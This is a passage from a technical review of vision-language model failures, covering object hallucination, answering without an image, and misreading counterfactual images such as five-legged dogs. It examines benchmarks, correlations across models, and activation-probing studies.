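In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained much larger gains by putting solved examples in the prompt. A model might receive pictures of a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot with the correct counts, followed by a new picture of a three-legged peacock. This method, called in-context learning, changes the input but not the model. The examples contain no information about the new picture, so if they help the model count the peacock's legs, it must already have been able to get the number from the image.

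The study covered five tasks: counting legs, naming an animal's colour, naming a road sign's shape, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Each set of examples included every possible answer about equally often and, where possible, equal numbers of ordinary and altered pictures. The researchers used Gemini to produce both kinds so that the altered pictures wouldn't stand out as artificial.

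The table shows how accuracy changed when the number of examples increased from zero to 16. Wang and colleagues write these changes with percent signs, but they are percentage points because each is the difference between two accuracies.

| Model and tasks | Altered images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B, all tasks | +27.2 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, all tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, counting | +29.4 | −6.3 |
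| Qwen3-VL 32B, counting | +32.6 | −7.0 |

The overall gains on altered images don't quite match the results for the separate tasks. Weighting the task results by the number of altered images the study lists gives a gain of about 23 points for the 235B model and about 18 for the 32B model. The pattern is the same with both sets of figures. The 4B and 8B versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered images.

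The models that improved on altered images must have used what was in the pictures to tell them from ordinary ones, because accuracy on ordinary images barely changed overall and fell by only 6 to 7 points in counting. If the examples had only taught the models to avoid the usual answer, as some early repairs for visual question answering did, the models would have avoided it on ordinary images too and done much worse on them.

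This is better evidence against a purely perceptual explanation than the tests of CLIP, but the gain doesn't show that the original prior was too strong for ordinary use. In the earlier illustration, the prior odds were 99 to 1 in favour of "four" and the visual evidence was 20 to 1 in favour of "five". After seeing several altered animals, a perfectly rational observer would expect more of them. If its prior odds for "four" fell to 2 to 1, the same visual evidence would make the overall odds 10 to 1 in favour of "five", and it would change its answer too.

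A model with a weaker prior is also more likely to misread an ordinary dog, which may be why accuracy on ordinary images fell in the counting task.

Examples helped less when the counting was harder. Gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Wang and colleagues also tested 450 pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no expected count. Examples didn't reliably help there, and for some numbers, including 10 and 15, accuracy was lower with examples than without. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B still answered only 53.7% of all the questions about animal legs correctly, up from 33.0%, while Gemma-4 31B went from 42.0% to 76.4%.

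Vo and colleagues reported that examples of altered animals didn't help, and that some reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in results to too few examples and too little variety in the answers to those examples. If every example shows an animal with five legs, a model can learn to answer "five" without counting. The studies also used different models, and nobody seems to have tried the newer set of examples on the older models.

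In another test without examples, Wang and colleagues looked for positions in the image sequence whose vectors translated into words for the subject, such as "peacock", and blocked the model from using them. Accuracy in the counting task rose by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 17.9 for Gemma-4 31B, more than when they blocked the same number of other positions at random. This result and the gains from blurring and from removing backgrounds suggest that recognising the subject helps cause the error.

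### Unfamiliar objects

Some images look unlike ordinary photographs but don't contradict what a model would expect to see. For example, Qwen3-VL 32B correctly counted up to eight circles in 93.8% of plain drawings of coloured shapes, without being given any examples. Looking unlike a photograph therefore isn't enough to cause failure, although drawings like these may be common in training data.

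Unfamiliar objects make hallucination more common. The 2022 captioning study by Dai and colleagues used photographs from NoCaps that contain objects outside the systems' caption training. Captions with a hallucinated object were 2.6 to 2.9 times as common on these photographs as on MSCOCO ones, depending on the encoder.

These photographs don't have to contradict common knowledge, so object hallucination can occur without such a contradiction. However, the captioning systems are old, and the two collections label objects differently. CHAIR depends on those labels, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

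The invented objects may still have come from expectation. In the POPE results from Jing and colleagues, moving from MSCOCO to NoCaps photographs lowered LLaVA-7B's scores much more on adversarial questions than on random ones. The odds formula predicts this if an unfamiliar scene weakens the visual evidence and leaves the prior unchanged, although the adversarial objects in the two sets may not be equally likely to draw a false "yes".

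### Damaged images

Corruption weakens the visual evidence more directly. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) corrupted images with noise, masking and region removal, then measured hallucination in LLaVA-1.6's descriptions of them on part of the AMBER benchmark. Hallucination increased with the strength of the corruption, as did the variation between the vectors that the model produced for different corrupted copies of the same image, which the researchers call feature instability.

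Removing a region of an image can remove an object, although the researchers describe their alterations as preserving the image's meaning. For example, a mask might cover the fork in a photograph of a dinner table, and the model might still mention a fork. If the benchmark's labels describe the unaltered photograph, this invented fork counts as correct. The true increase in invented objects may therefore be larger than the measured one.

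It is also unclear whether unstable vectors cause hallucination or whether damage to the image increases both. Sarker and colleagues trained the model to produce similar vectors for damaged copies of an image, and both instability and hallucination fell. But the same stage of training also pulled the model's descriptions towards accurate captions and away from hallucinated ones, which should reduce hallucination whatever happens to the vectors, so the more stable vectors may not have caused the drop. Using both kinds of training worked better than using either alone.

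Their mathematical argument has a similar limit. It assumes that a small change in an image's vector causes at most a proportionally small change in the probabilities of the model's responses:

|P(hallucination | z) − P(hallucination | μ)| ≤ L × the distance between z and μ

Here z is the vector for one version of the image, μ is the average vector over damaged versions, and L is a constant for the language model's sensitivity. If the vectors stay close to μ, damage can't change the hallucination rate much. But the rate could still be high, and Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't guarantee a reduction.

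Damaging an image doesn't always push a model towards the expected answer. Two of the models Lan and colleagues tested usually chose "unknown" for very noisy images when they had that option. A request for a description offers no such option, so a model may fill in details for which it would answer "unknown" if asked directly. The higher hallucination rates on damaged images may therefore partly reflect training that rarely rewards declining to answer, as well as weak visual evidence.

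### Measuring shifts in bits

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a general relationship between distance from the training data and the quality of a model's answers. It compares ordinary test data with 61 shifted versions, 34 artificial and 27 natural. A pilot with four LLaVA models used changed photographs, questions translated into other languages, or both. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers, and a model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it won. Win rates fell as the shifts became larger, and fell most when both the photographs and the questions changed.

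A win rate depends on the judge, so Oh and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't need one. Mutual information is the amount that one thing reveals about another. For example, if a model gives the same answer to every query, its answers reveal nothing about the queries and the mutual information is zero. Its size also depends on the subject, since medical answers may use a narrower vocabulary than general ones. Effective mutual information (EMI) corrects for this by subtracting the value for the reference answers:

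EMI = I(query; model's answer) − I(query; reference answer)

Oh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference in EMI between ordinary and shifted data, which depends on how different the inputs and outputs are. They report strong correlations between EMI and win rate, and between the EMI differences and their bounds. This supports the idea that larger shifts allow larger losses, but an upper bound doesn't imply that every large shift causes a large loss.

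For blind answering, the bigger problem is that the query includes both the question and the image, so an answer based on the question alone can still reveal a lot about the query. Suppose there are four equally common questions, each with two possible answers that belong to no other question. The image determines which of the two is correct, with equal odds. A correct answer then carries 3 bits of information about the query, 2 from the question and 1 from the image.

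| Model | Mutual information | EMI |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers correctly | 3 bits | 0 |
| Ignores the image and gives one fixed answer per question | 2 bits | −1 |
| Uses the image but always gives the wrong answer of the two | 3 bits | 0 |

The last model is never right, but its EMI is perfect because the whole query can be recovered from its answers. The model that ignores images loses 1 bit here, but this loss, like the training penalty, shrinks when the answers are predictable. If the usual answer to each question is correct 99% of the time, a model that always gives it has an EMI of −0.081, almost the same as that of a model that reads every image perfectly.

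The measure for detecting blind answering is the conditional mutual information from the previous section, computed with the model's own answers: I(image; model's answer | question). It is 1 bit for the first and third models and zero for the second. EMI combines it with the information from the question, so a small loss of EMI doesn't show that the image still influences the answer.

The measures of distance can also miss a wrong image. Oh and colleagues define visual shifts by changes in the collection of images and text shifts by changes in the collection of questions. If a hospital system swaps chest X-rays between patients, both collections stay the same, so the swap counts as neither kind of shift. Only a comparison of how images and questions are paired would reveal it.

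### Comparing the kinds of shift

The studies measure different things, and few measure how much the image influenced the answer:

| Kind of shift | Wrong answers | Invented objects | Influence of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts common knowledge | Large increase; in CounterCount, 77% of errors were the usual number | Not measured for whole objects, but models often reported missing parts | Tested indirectly, by hiding the subject or giving examples |
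| Breaks a pattern in the picture | 22.44% correct; 43.45% of answers followed the pattern | Not measured | Not measured |
| Contains unfamiliar objects | Lower POPE accuracy, especially on adversarial questions | Almost three times as common in old captioning systems | Not measured |
| Damaged by noise, masking or removed regions | Lower POPE accuracy | Increased with the damage | Image vectors became less stable, but their effect on the answer was not measured |
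| Different photographs or translated questions | Lower win rate | Not measured separately | Measured only together with the influence of the question |

Distance from the training data alone appears to increase errors and invented objects. The evidence that models fall back on expectation is much stronger for contradictory images, partly because only those images have a correct answer that differs from the expected one. For wrong images, researchers usually measure the mirage rate, which doesn't show whether the image affected the model's choice of answer.

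No study in the table varied distance and contradiction independently on the same pictures. A study could do this by showing each dog with four legs and with five, as a clear photograph, a damaged photograph and a sketch, and asking each question again without a picture. If damage and unfamiliar style made models answer "four" more often for five-legged dogs without causing miscounts of ordinary dogs, distance would be making models rely more on expectation. If the errors also included "three" and "six" for both kinds of dog, distance would mainly be making the legs harder to count.

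## Whether the failures occur in the same models and on the same images

If the three failures have one cause, models prone to one should be prone to the others, and images that trigger one should tend to trigger the others. The three explanations lead to different predictions. If models give too much weight to language priors, the models that do this most should do badly on all three. If the cause is poor perception, models that hallucinate objects should also misread unusual images, but they need not be prone to blind answering. If blind answering comes from training that rarely rewards declining, how often a model does it should have little to do with how well it handles the images it does receive.

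A correlation between these failures across models would be only weak evidence of a shared cause, because a better model may be better at everything for unrelated reasons. The failures could also share a cause without correlating if nearly every model answers blindly, because the models would then differ too little on that failure.

### Erasing an object and keeping its companions

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured how much the rest of a scene leads a model to report an absent object. For each type of object in MSCOCO, they listed the five other types most strongly associated with it, which they call its partners. They then took 100 photographs, erased every labelled example of one type of object from each, and filled the gaps with plausible background, leaving the partners in place. For example, a model might receive a photograph of a desk with a keyboard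 and a monitor but no mouse, and have to say whether there is a mouse.

A model could get this wrong simply because it says "yes" to most questions. As a control, Mohammad and Younis asked about an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe, in the same edited photograph. Context reliance is the difference between the two error rates. Since "yes" is wrong in both cases, it can be written as:

context reliance = average probability of "yes" for the erased object − average probability of "yes" for the unrelated object

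Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 50% for the mouse and 10% for the giraffe, while another gives 50% and 45%. Both are equally wrong about the mouse, but the first has a context reliance of 0.40 and the second 0.05. The second model's error comes mostly from a general tendency to say "yes", which Mohammad and Younis call answer bias.

Using the same edited photograph for both questions also cancels any general effect of the editing, but not the effect of traces of the erased object, such as a shadow. A separate object detector still found the object in 20 of the 100 edited photographs. Excluding those 20 lowered average context reliance across 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228, so part of the measured reliance was probably a response to traces. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

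### Predicting hallucination on ordinary photographs

Mohammad and Younis then tested whether context reliance predicts hallucination on unedited photographs. They used 558 questions, again from MSCOCO, about objects that the scene suggests but does not contain. They also used DASH-B, a collection of web images chosen because they make vision-language models hallucinate. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated.

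| Test | Models | Context reliance | Context reliance with answer bias held fixed | Answer bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited MSCOCO photographs | 18 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| DASH-B | 30 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| DASH-B, new models only | 9 | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.98 |

On MSCOCO, the correlation barely changes when answer bias is held fixed, so context reliance measures more than how readily a model says "yes". The correlation also holds among models of the same family. However, Mohammad and Younis used these same 18 models to design their method, so the 0.78 correlation is not an independent test.

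The DASH-B results are weaker. Answer bias predicts them better than context reliance does, and among the nine models not used in the design, context reliance adds no predictive power beyond answer bias. Nine models are too few to be conclusive, especially since six share one architecture.

Even the MSCOCO result connects two very similar tests. Both ask whether an object is present in a scene that suggests it, when the right answer is "no". The correlation shows that a model's tendency to answer "yes" is fairly stable and carries over from edited to natural pictures, but not that models with this tendency also answer blindly or miscount the legs of an unusual dog.

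### Choosing a model in advance

Mohammad and Younis had a practical aim, which was to choose the best model for a new set of images without running every candidate on it. Their score, Shift-Reliance Alignment, adds context reliance to a model's error on ordinary questions (its source error). With scene context as the only influence, it is:

predicted error = source error + context reliance × share of misleading questions

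A question is misleading if it asks about an absent object when at least two of that object's partners are present. If model A has a source error of 5% and a context reliance of 0.30, and model B has 10% and 0.10, the score predicts equal error rates when 25% of questions are misleading. A has the lower predicted error below that share. At 80%, the predicted error rates are 29% for A and 18% for B.

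The researchers settled the method and their predictions before testing this on new images from two other collections, Objects365 and OpenImages. They had 21 candidate models, and about 80% of the questions were misleading. Ranking the models by source error alone put InternVL3-14B first on all eight test sets, while ranking them by the full score put Qwen2.5-VL-7B first. Switching from InternVL3-14B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B reduced the error from 30.4% to 18.8%.

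This prediction was made in advance and succeeded, but all eight test sets compare the same two models, so it is closer to one success than eight. A simpler rule, choosing the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on POPE's adversarial questions, also leads to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers had also predicted that their score would put the 21 models in roughly the right order. Its average correlation with the models' actual errors was about 0.5 on both collections.

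The same test failed on new MSCOCO images. The score again selected Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but that model's error rate was 6.4%, compared with 6.6% for InternVL3-14B, a difference that could easily be chance. In a later analysis, Mohammad and Younis found that all 21 models answered about 70% of MSCOCO's misleading questions correctly, compared with 31% on OpenImages and 35% to 41% on Objects365. InternVL3-14B's error rate was only 3 to 5 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's on these questions, and it was 15 to 18 points lower on questions about objects that were present. Because there were four misleading questions for each question about a present object, the two differences almost exactly cancel.

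So how much more a model with high context reliance hallucinates depends on the images. The models may have done better on MSCOCO because they saw its images in training, but the researchers did not test this.

CueDial is a benchmark of 32,621 yes/no questions with the answers of 40 models. It can produce test sets in which anywhere from none to half of the questions are misleading, while keeping half of the correct answers "yes". A question is misleading because of either the scene or text in the picture, such as a pasted sentence denying that a visible object is there. Models misled by pasted text remained confident (0.86 on average, compared with 0.94 on clean images), and choosing the most confident model could give an error more than 40 points above the best model's. Shift-Reliance Alignment kept the error within 3 points of the best model's. It did less well when the scene was misleading.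 Methods that ran every candidate on the test images beat it on three collections, and even source error beat it on MSCOCO.

### Signs against a single general weakness

Another result from Mohammad and Younis suggests that models differ in more than how well they use images. Across the 18 models, the ranking by error on questions about random objects correlated at −0.15 with the ranking by hallucination of objects the scene suggests. If one weakness caused both kinds of error, the correlation should be clearly positive.

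With so few models, though, a correlation of −0.15 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to +0.35. The two rankings are also based on different mistakes. Error on random objects includes missing an object that is present, which a model that readily says "yes" rarely does. On the MSCOCO hallucination questions, models that missed fewer present objects tended to hallucinate more (correlation −0.55). Adding misses and false reports could therefore hide a relationship that each would show separately. This may also be why overall POPE error was a poor guide to the best model on Objects365 and OpenImages, although false "yes" answers on the adversarial questions were a good one.

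The other result concerns text reliance, the extra error a model makes when a sentence pasted into the picture denies a visible object rather than confirms it. Its correlation with context reliance was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 0.20. It is therefore unclear whether models that follow a misleading scene also tend to follow misleading text, and they may be less likely to.

This is little evidence about language priors, because the model has to read the sentence in the image before the sentence can mislead it. Poor vision can therefore protect a model. In a related test, for example, LLaVA-1.5 couldn't read the words that Mohammad and Younis pasted in as labels. The two measures also favour opposite answers, since the text suggests "no" and the scene suggests "yes". Text reliance isn't a single trait either. How far handwritten stickers naming an absent object misled the models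 had a correlation of −0.50 with reliance on sentences denying an object, but 0.76 with reliance on pasted words of the same kind as the stickers. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that ten models had a preference for misleading passages supplied beside an image, a further behaviour that need not follow either measure.

### How much of the image POPE requires

Comparisons between the failures often use POPE for object hallucination, so it matters what a POPE score measures. Lan and colleagues tested this by deleting image vectors at random after the encoder had produced them. With three quarters of the vectors gone, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the vectors removed than with all of them. (One formula in the study defines the ratio as the share kept, but the results and discussion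 treat it as the share removed.)

POPE does require vision, since accuracy fell to about chance when the models received no image. But random deletion rarely removes all of an object, because an object usually covers several patches. If a cup covers eight patches and each has a 75% chance of deletion, the chance of losing all eight is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. As Lan and colleagues point out, the encoder also mixes information between patches, so the remaining vectors may still carry some information from the deleted ones. Half of POPE's questions are also about objects that aren't in the image, so deletion can't hide them.

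Blacking out three quarters of the picture itself lowered the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B by 18 percentage points each. Lan and colleagues call the two experiments qualitatively similar, but the gap between 3 and 18 points suggests that much of the apparent robustness came from redundancy in the encoder's output.

POPE therefore tests whether a model can roughly identify what is in a picture. A model can do well on it and still miscount legs, so a weak correlation between scores on POPE and on counterfactual images would not show that object hallucination and the misreading of unusual images have different causes.

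Errors in POPE's labels add further noise. Based on an audit for CueDial, Mohammad and Younis estimate that 8.5% of the labels are wrong or ambiguous. That is large compared with the differences between good models, and hard to reconcile with Lan and colleagues' results, where even LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.94. Other studies report lower scores for that model, so Lan and colleagues may have used an easier set of questions.

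### Missing images and replaced objects in the same models

Lan and colleagues also altered the object named in each question, using only POPE questions where the object was present. They covered its exact shape in black, covered the whole rectangle around it, or used Gemini-3 to replace it with an unrelated object. The table shows how often six models still answered that the original object was there, and how often they chose "unknown" in the separate test that offered this option.

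| Model | "Yes", shape covered | "Yes", rectangle covered | "Yes", object replaced | "Unknown", no image | "Unknown", heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87% | 71% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 59% | 50% | 0% | 78% |
| InternVL3-8B | 80% | 57% | 37% | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 90% | 74% | 35% | 0% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94% | 84% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 44% | 27% | 0% | 3% |

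Answering "yes" about a covered object isn't always a failure. A black shape with the outline of a dog is good evidence that the picture contained a dog, and even a black rectangle at the end of a lead suggests one. Replacing the object is a better test because something else is visible in its place. Rates of 27% to 63% are high when the answer should be "no", although some pictures may contain traces of the original or another object of the same kind.

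The models that said "yes" most often about covered objects were not the ones that said it most often about replaced objects. Based on the figures, the rank correlation across the six models was only about 0.09. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest rate of "yes" answers for both kinds of covering but the second lowest for replacement. This may be because the model infers a hidden object from its surroundings but accepts clear evidence that something else is there.

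How often a model declined to answer doesn't match how often it failed in other ways either. Gemma-3-12B usually declined under heavy noise, but it was among the models most likely to report an object that had been replaced. With no image, the models declined at rates too similar to compare with their hallucination rates, so these results can't show whether models that answer blindly also hallucinate more. Lan and colleagues did not calculate correlations between their tests.

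### Blind answering and the benefit of having the image

Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on ten domains. For each of the 50 combinations, they measured the share of questions the model answered without the image and the accuracy it gained from having the image. The correlation between the two was −0.411, so models tended to gain less from the image where they answered blindly more often.

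That is what a shared cause would predict if models that answer blindly also neglect the images they receive. But Ahmed and colleagues warn that the correlation mostly reflects a difference between question formats. Two domains illustrate this:

| Domain | Format | Answered without the image | Declined without the image | Accuracy gained from the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | Almost all open-ended | 39% | 43% | 77 points |
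| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Multiple choice | 86% | 0% | 3 points |

Without seeing the image, a model with some knowledge of biology can make a reasonable choice among five options, and the multiple-choice format encourages it to pick one. It would have little basis for stating the total on an invoice it can't see. The features of a question that encourage blind answers therefore also reduce how much the image can add, whichever model is answering.

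Within each question format, the correlation was close to zero for multiple-choice questions (−0.07) and open-ended ones (−0.05). It was −0.48 for yes/no questions, but that figure rests on ten combinations from only two domains. Across the averages of the five models, the correlation was positive (+0.57), though five points are far too few for a firm conclusion.

GPT-5.5 returned empty responses to 79% of the questions without images, which made its rate of blind answering look low. Excluding this model strengthens the overall correlation to −0.691 but doesn't remove the problem of format. The analysis identifies questions that models tend to answer blind, but it doesn't show which models are prone to doing this. It also doesn't measure hallucination, since a small gain in accuracy can occur when the text gives away the answer.

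### Whether the same images cause different failures

If the failures share a cause, they should also tend to occur on the same images within a single model. For example, if a model invents a sink in a cluttered photograph of a kitchen because it perceives the photograph poorly, it should also be more likely to get other questions about that photograph wrong. When the image is missing, the comparison has to be made between questions instead, and the model's wrong guesses without the image should reappear as errors when it is given the image.

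Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, compared two measures for each of 200 images. The first was accuracy on questions about objects' relations, colours and counts, and about which part belongs to what. The second was how often LLaVA-1.5-7B gave wrong answers to up to six questions about whether an object was present. The correlation was about −0.05 for each of three models, with a 95% interval of about −0.19 to 0.09.

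Chodavarapu concludes that the result rules out a moderate correlation. That is true of the correlation between the two measurements, but both are noisy. The test set has 423 questions for its 200 images, so a typical image has only about two, and its accuracy can often be only 0%, 50% or 100%. Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

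Reliability is the share of the variation between images that isn't noise. If it were 0.3 for one measure and 0.4 for the other, a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as −0.17, which is inside the reported interval. These reliabilities are illustrative, but values that low are plausible with so few questions.

Some of the questions were also a poor measure of vision. On a larger set of 500 questions about parts and wholes, six models scored 66% to 95% when a plain gray image replaced the photograph, and some scored higher with the gray image than with the photograph. All the questions were about objects that were present, so the result concerns the understanding of ordinary scenes and, of the three failures, only object hallucination. It doesn't support a shared cause, and it is only weak evidence against one.

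There is better evidence that the same images can make different models hallucinate. Researchers originally selected the DASH-B images because they made PaliGemma and LLaVA-NeXT hallucinate, and Mohammad and Younis found that most of their 21 candidate models hallucinated on them too. Something about these images, or about associations the models share, must therefore lead the models to report objects that are absent.

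Agreement between models can also come from a faulty answer key. For the CueDial audit, Mohammad and Younis collected 837 questions, from sets other than DASH-B, that at least 27 of 30 models had answered against the label. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the models compared, checked the questions without access to the labels or the models' answers. It judged 722 labels wrong and 107 unclear, and accepted only eight. A person who checked a small sample agreed with most of its judgements. So outside collections chosen to be difficult, few questions with a clear and correct label misled almost every model.

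### Comparisons across studies

None of the studies discussed here measures all three failures in the same models and reports how they correlate. Lan and colleagues come closest. They tested one group of models on missing images, absent objects and altered pictures, but not on images that contradict common knowledge. The studies of five-legged dogs and similar pictures did not measure mirage rates.

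A few models appear in more than one study, so their results can be roughly compared. Among the ten models that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest mirage rate before that training (45%) and Idefics3-8B the highest (88%). Qwen2.5-VL-7B was also the best model, or within 3 points of the best, on all eight new Objects365 and OpenImages test sets with mostly misleading questions, which fits the idea of a shared cause.

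Idefics3-8B is an exception, because it answered most questions without valid evidence but was also among the best models at judging whether an object was in a picture designed to mislead it. On a DASH-B test set where about half of the questions were about absent objects, Mohammad and Younis measured its error at 10.5%, the lowest of their 21 candidate models, compared with 25.5% for InternVL3-14B. However, the studies used different questions and prompts, and Mohammad and Younis ran Idefics3-8B in a compressed form.

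## Whether the failures share an internal mechanism

Comparing models' scores can't settle whether two failures have the same cause, because different internal faults can produce the same wrong answer. A more direct approach is to examine a model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer for each position in its sequence. Researchers have done this for all three failures, but mostly in separate studies with different models and methods.

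### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a banana in a picture is blue. If it works on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes. They have three common ways to do this:

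- patching: copying activations from one run of the model into another
- ablation: setting the output of a component, such as an attention head, to zero (each layer has several such heads, which carry out the attention step in parallel)
- steering: adding a fixed vector to the activations

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, show that detecting a colour in a model's activations isn't enough to predict its answer. They gave ten models pictures of recoloured objects and trained probes to detect the altered colour. The probes already had an AUC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through each model's layers. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The probes' confidence was almost the same whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow" for a blue banana. The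 strength of the visual signal barely predicted which answer the model gave (AUC 0.528).

This is evidence against the idea that these models answer "yellow" because their encoders lose the colour, but it doesn't rule the idea out. The probes may have detected something else that accompanies the new colour, such as traces of the editing. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific labels would be a more targeted test.

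They also patched activations from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Replacing the activations at every position in one layer changed between 60% and 84% of the answers from the altered colour to the usual one, and the image positions accounted for most of the effect. This amounts to swapping the picture partway through the computation, so a model that uses the picture properly should then answer "yellow". The experiment shows that colour information passes through that layer, but it doesn't explain why a model that receives a blue banana sometimes answers "yellow".

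### Probes for blind answering

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of blind answering in runs where the model did have an image. A response to an image doesn't reveal whether the model used it. They therefore ran each question with and without the image, and used the two responses to label the one with the image:

- mirage-like: both responses give the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts)
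- non-mirage-like: without the image, the model expresses uncertainty or states that it can't answer
- ambiguous: the model answers without the image, but the two responses differ in their answer or wording

They left the ambiguous responses out of their main experiments. To stop the probes from succeeding just by recognising a topic, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. When one wording led to a mirage-like response and another to a non-mirage-like one, they paired the two. The paired questions have the same image and ask for the same information.

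The main results cover two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers dropped a third model, GLM-4.6-flash, and the MicroVQA benchmark because each yielded too few non-mirage responses. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on the pairs, using the main activations of each layer, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model and what the classifier receives | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
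|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis: activations with the image | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis: difference between activations with and without the image | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| Ovis: words of the response only | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen: activations with the image | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen: difference between activations with and without the image | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen: words of the response only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

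The difference probes are by far the most accurate, but they use activations from the run without the image, and the labels partly come from that same run. If a model writes nearly the same response in both runs, the label is "mirage-like" and the activations will probably be similar too, which makes the probes' high accuracy less surprising.

The probes that use only the run with the image avoid this problem. Their accuracy is above chance, though only modestly for Qwen on two of the benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues compared them with a classifier that received only the words of the response, and concluded that the probes detect more than surface wording. However, that classifier didn't receive the questions, and the two questions in a pair are worded differently, so the probes may partly detect phrasing in the questions that makes a model more likely to notice a missing image. Some samples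 are also very small, with only 18 paired responses for Ovis on MedXpertQA.

The labels are proxies, as Ben-Levi and colleagues say. Suppose a model guesses without an image that a chest X-ray is normal, and the guess is correct. If the model examines the X-ray carefully when given it and describes it in similar words, its response still counts as mirage-like. The non-mirage label also depends entirely on what the model does without the image. So the probes may be predicting whether a model would answer a question blindly, rather than whether it ignored the image it had.

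### Two proposed mechanisms

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that blind answering has two mechanisms. In the first, textual bias, the model works out an answer from patterns in the question without using any visual representation. In the second, which they call a spurious image, the question leads the model to form a false visual representation, and the model answers as though it had seen what that representation contains. The second mechanism is close to the idea that a model fills in a missing image with a likely one.

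Their main evidence is that the probes work best on VQA-RAD. They expect VQA-RAD to involve mostly spurious images because its short questions contain few clues. They expect the other two benchmarks to involve a mixture. If the two mechanisms correspond to different directions in the activations, a single probe should do worse on a mixture.

To measure how much the text gives away, they use a quantity called the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI):

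PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average PHI is 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, these averages mean that the question typically makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable on MMMU-Pro and about a third less probable on VQA-RAD.

A low PHI doesn't show that a model formed a false image, because the index covers only the correct answer. If a question makes a model confident in a wrong answer, PHI is negative even though the model is relying entirely on the text. Question format may also matter, because MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA list their answer options, which could make the correct option more probable just by showing what kind of answer to give.

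Another of their results fits the proposal poorly. They used GPT-5-mini to separate the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions that a person could answer from the text from those that require the image, then trained a separate Qwen probe on each group. If the groups involved different mechanisms, each probe should do better on the kind of question it was trained on, but neither did. The probe trained on text-answerable questions was right 60.0% of the time on those and 61.4% on image-dependent ones. The probe trained on image-dependent questions was right 58.0% of the time on those and 58.2% on text-answerable ones. Ben-Levi and colleagues reply that a model may not need the image for the same questions a person does.

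They describe the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and leave causal tests, such as steering, ablation and patching, to later work. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the study has no wrong-image condition. Tests by Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in how models turn internal representations into responses, but these tests don't establish causally where the decision occurs either.

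### When the picture overrides the prior

Research on unusual images has gone further in changing activations. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, a collection of paired pictures in which one shows an object as it usually is and the other contradicts common knowledge. It has 575 pairs for colour, such as a red and a blue strawberry, and 877 for relative size, such as a fly drawn larger than a strawberry. To make the altered colours surprising, the researchers picked each from the five common colours that LLaVA-Next ranked least likely for the object. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the same collection.

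Three models were asked two questions for each colour picture, one about the picture itself ("What color is this strawberry?") and one about general knowledge ("What color are most strawberries?").

| Question and picture | LLaVA-Next | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This", ordinary colour | 82.1% | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| "This", altered colour | 81.7% | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| "Most", ordinary colour | 84.2% | 87.1% | 84.5% |
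| "Most", altered colour | 37.9% | 47.5% | 43.3% |

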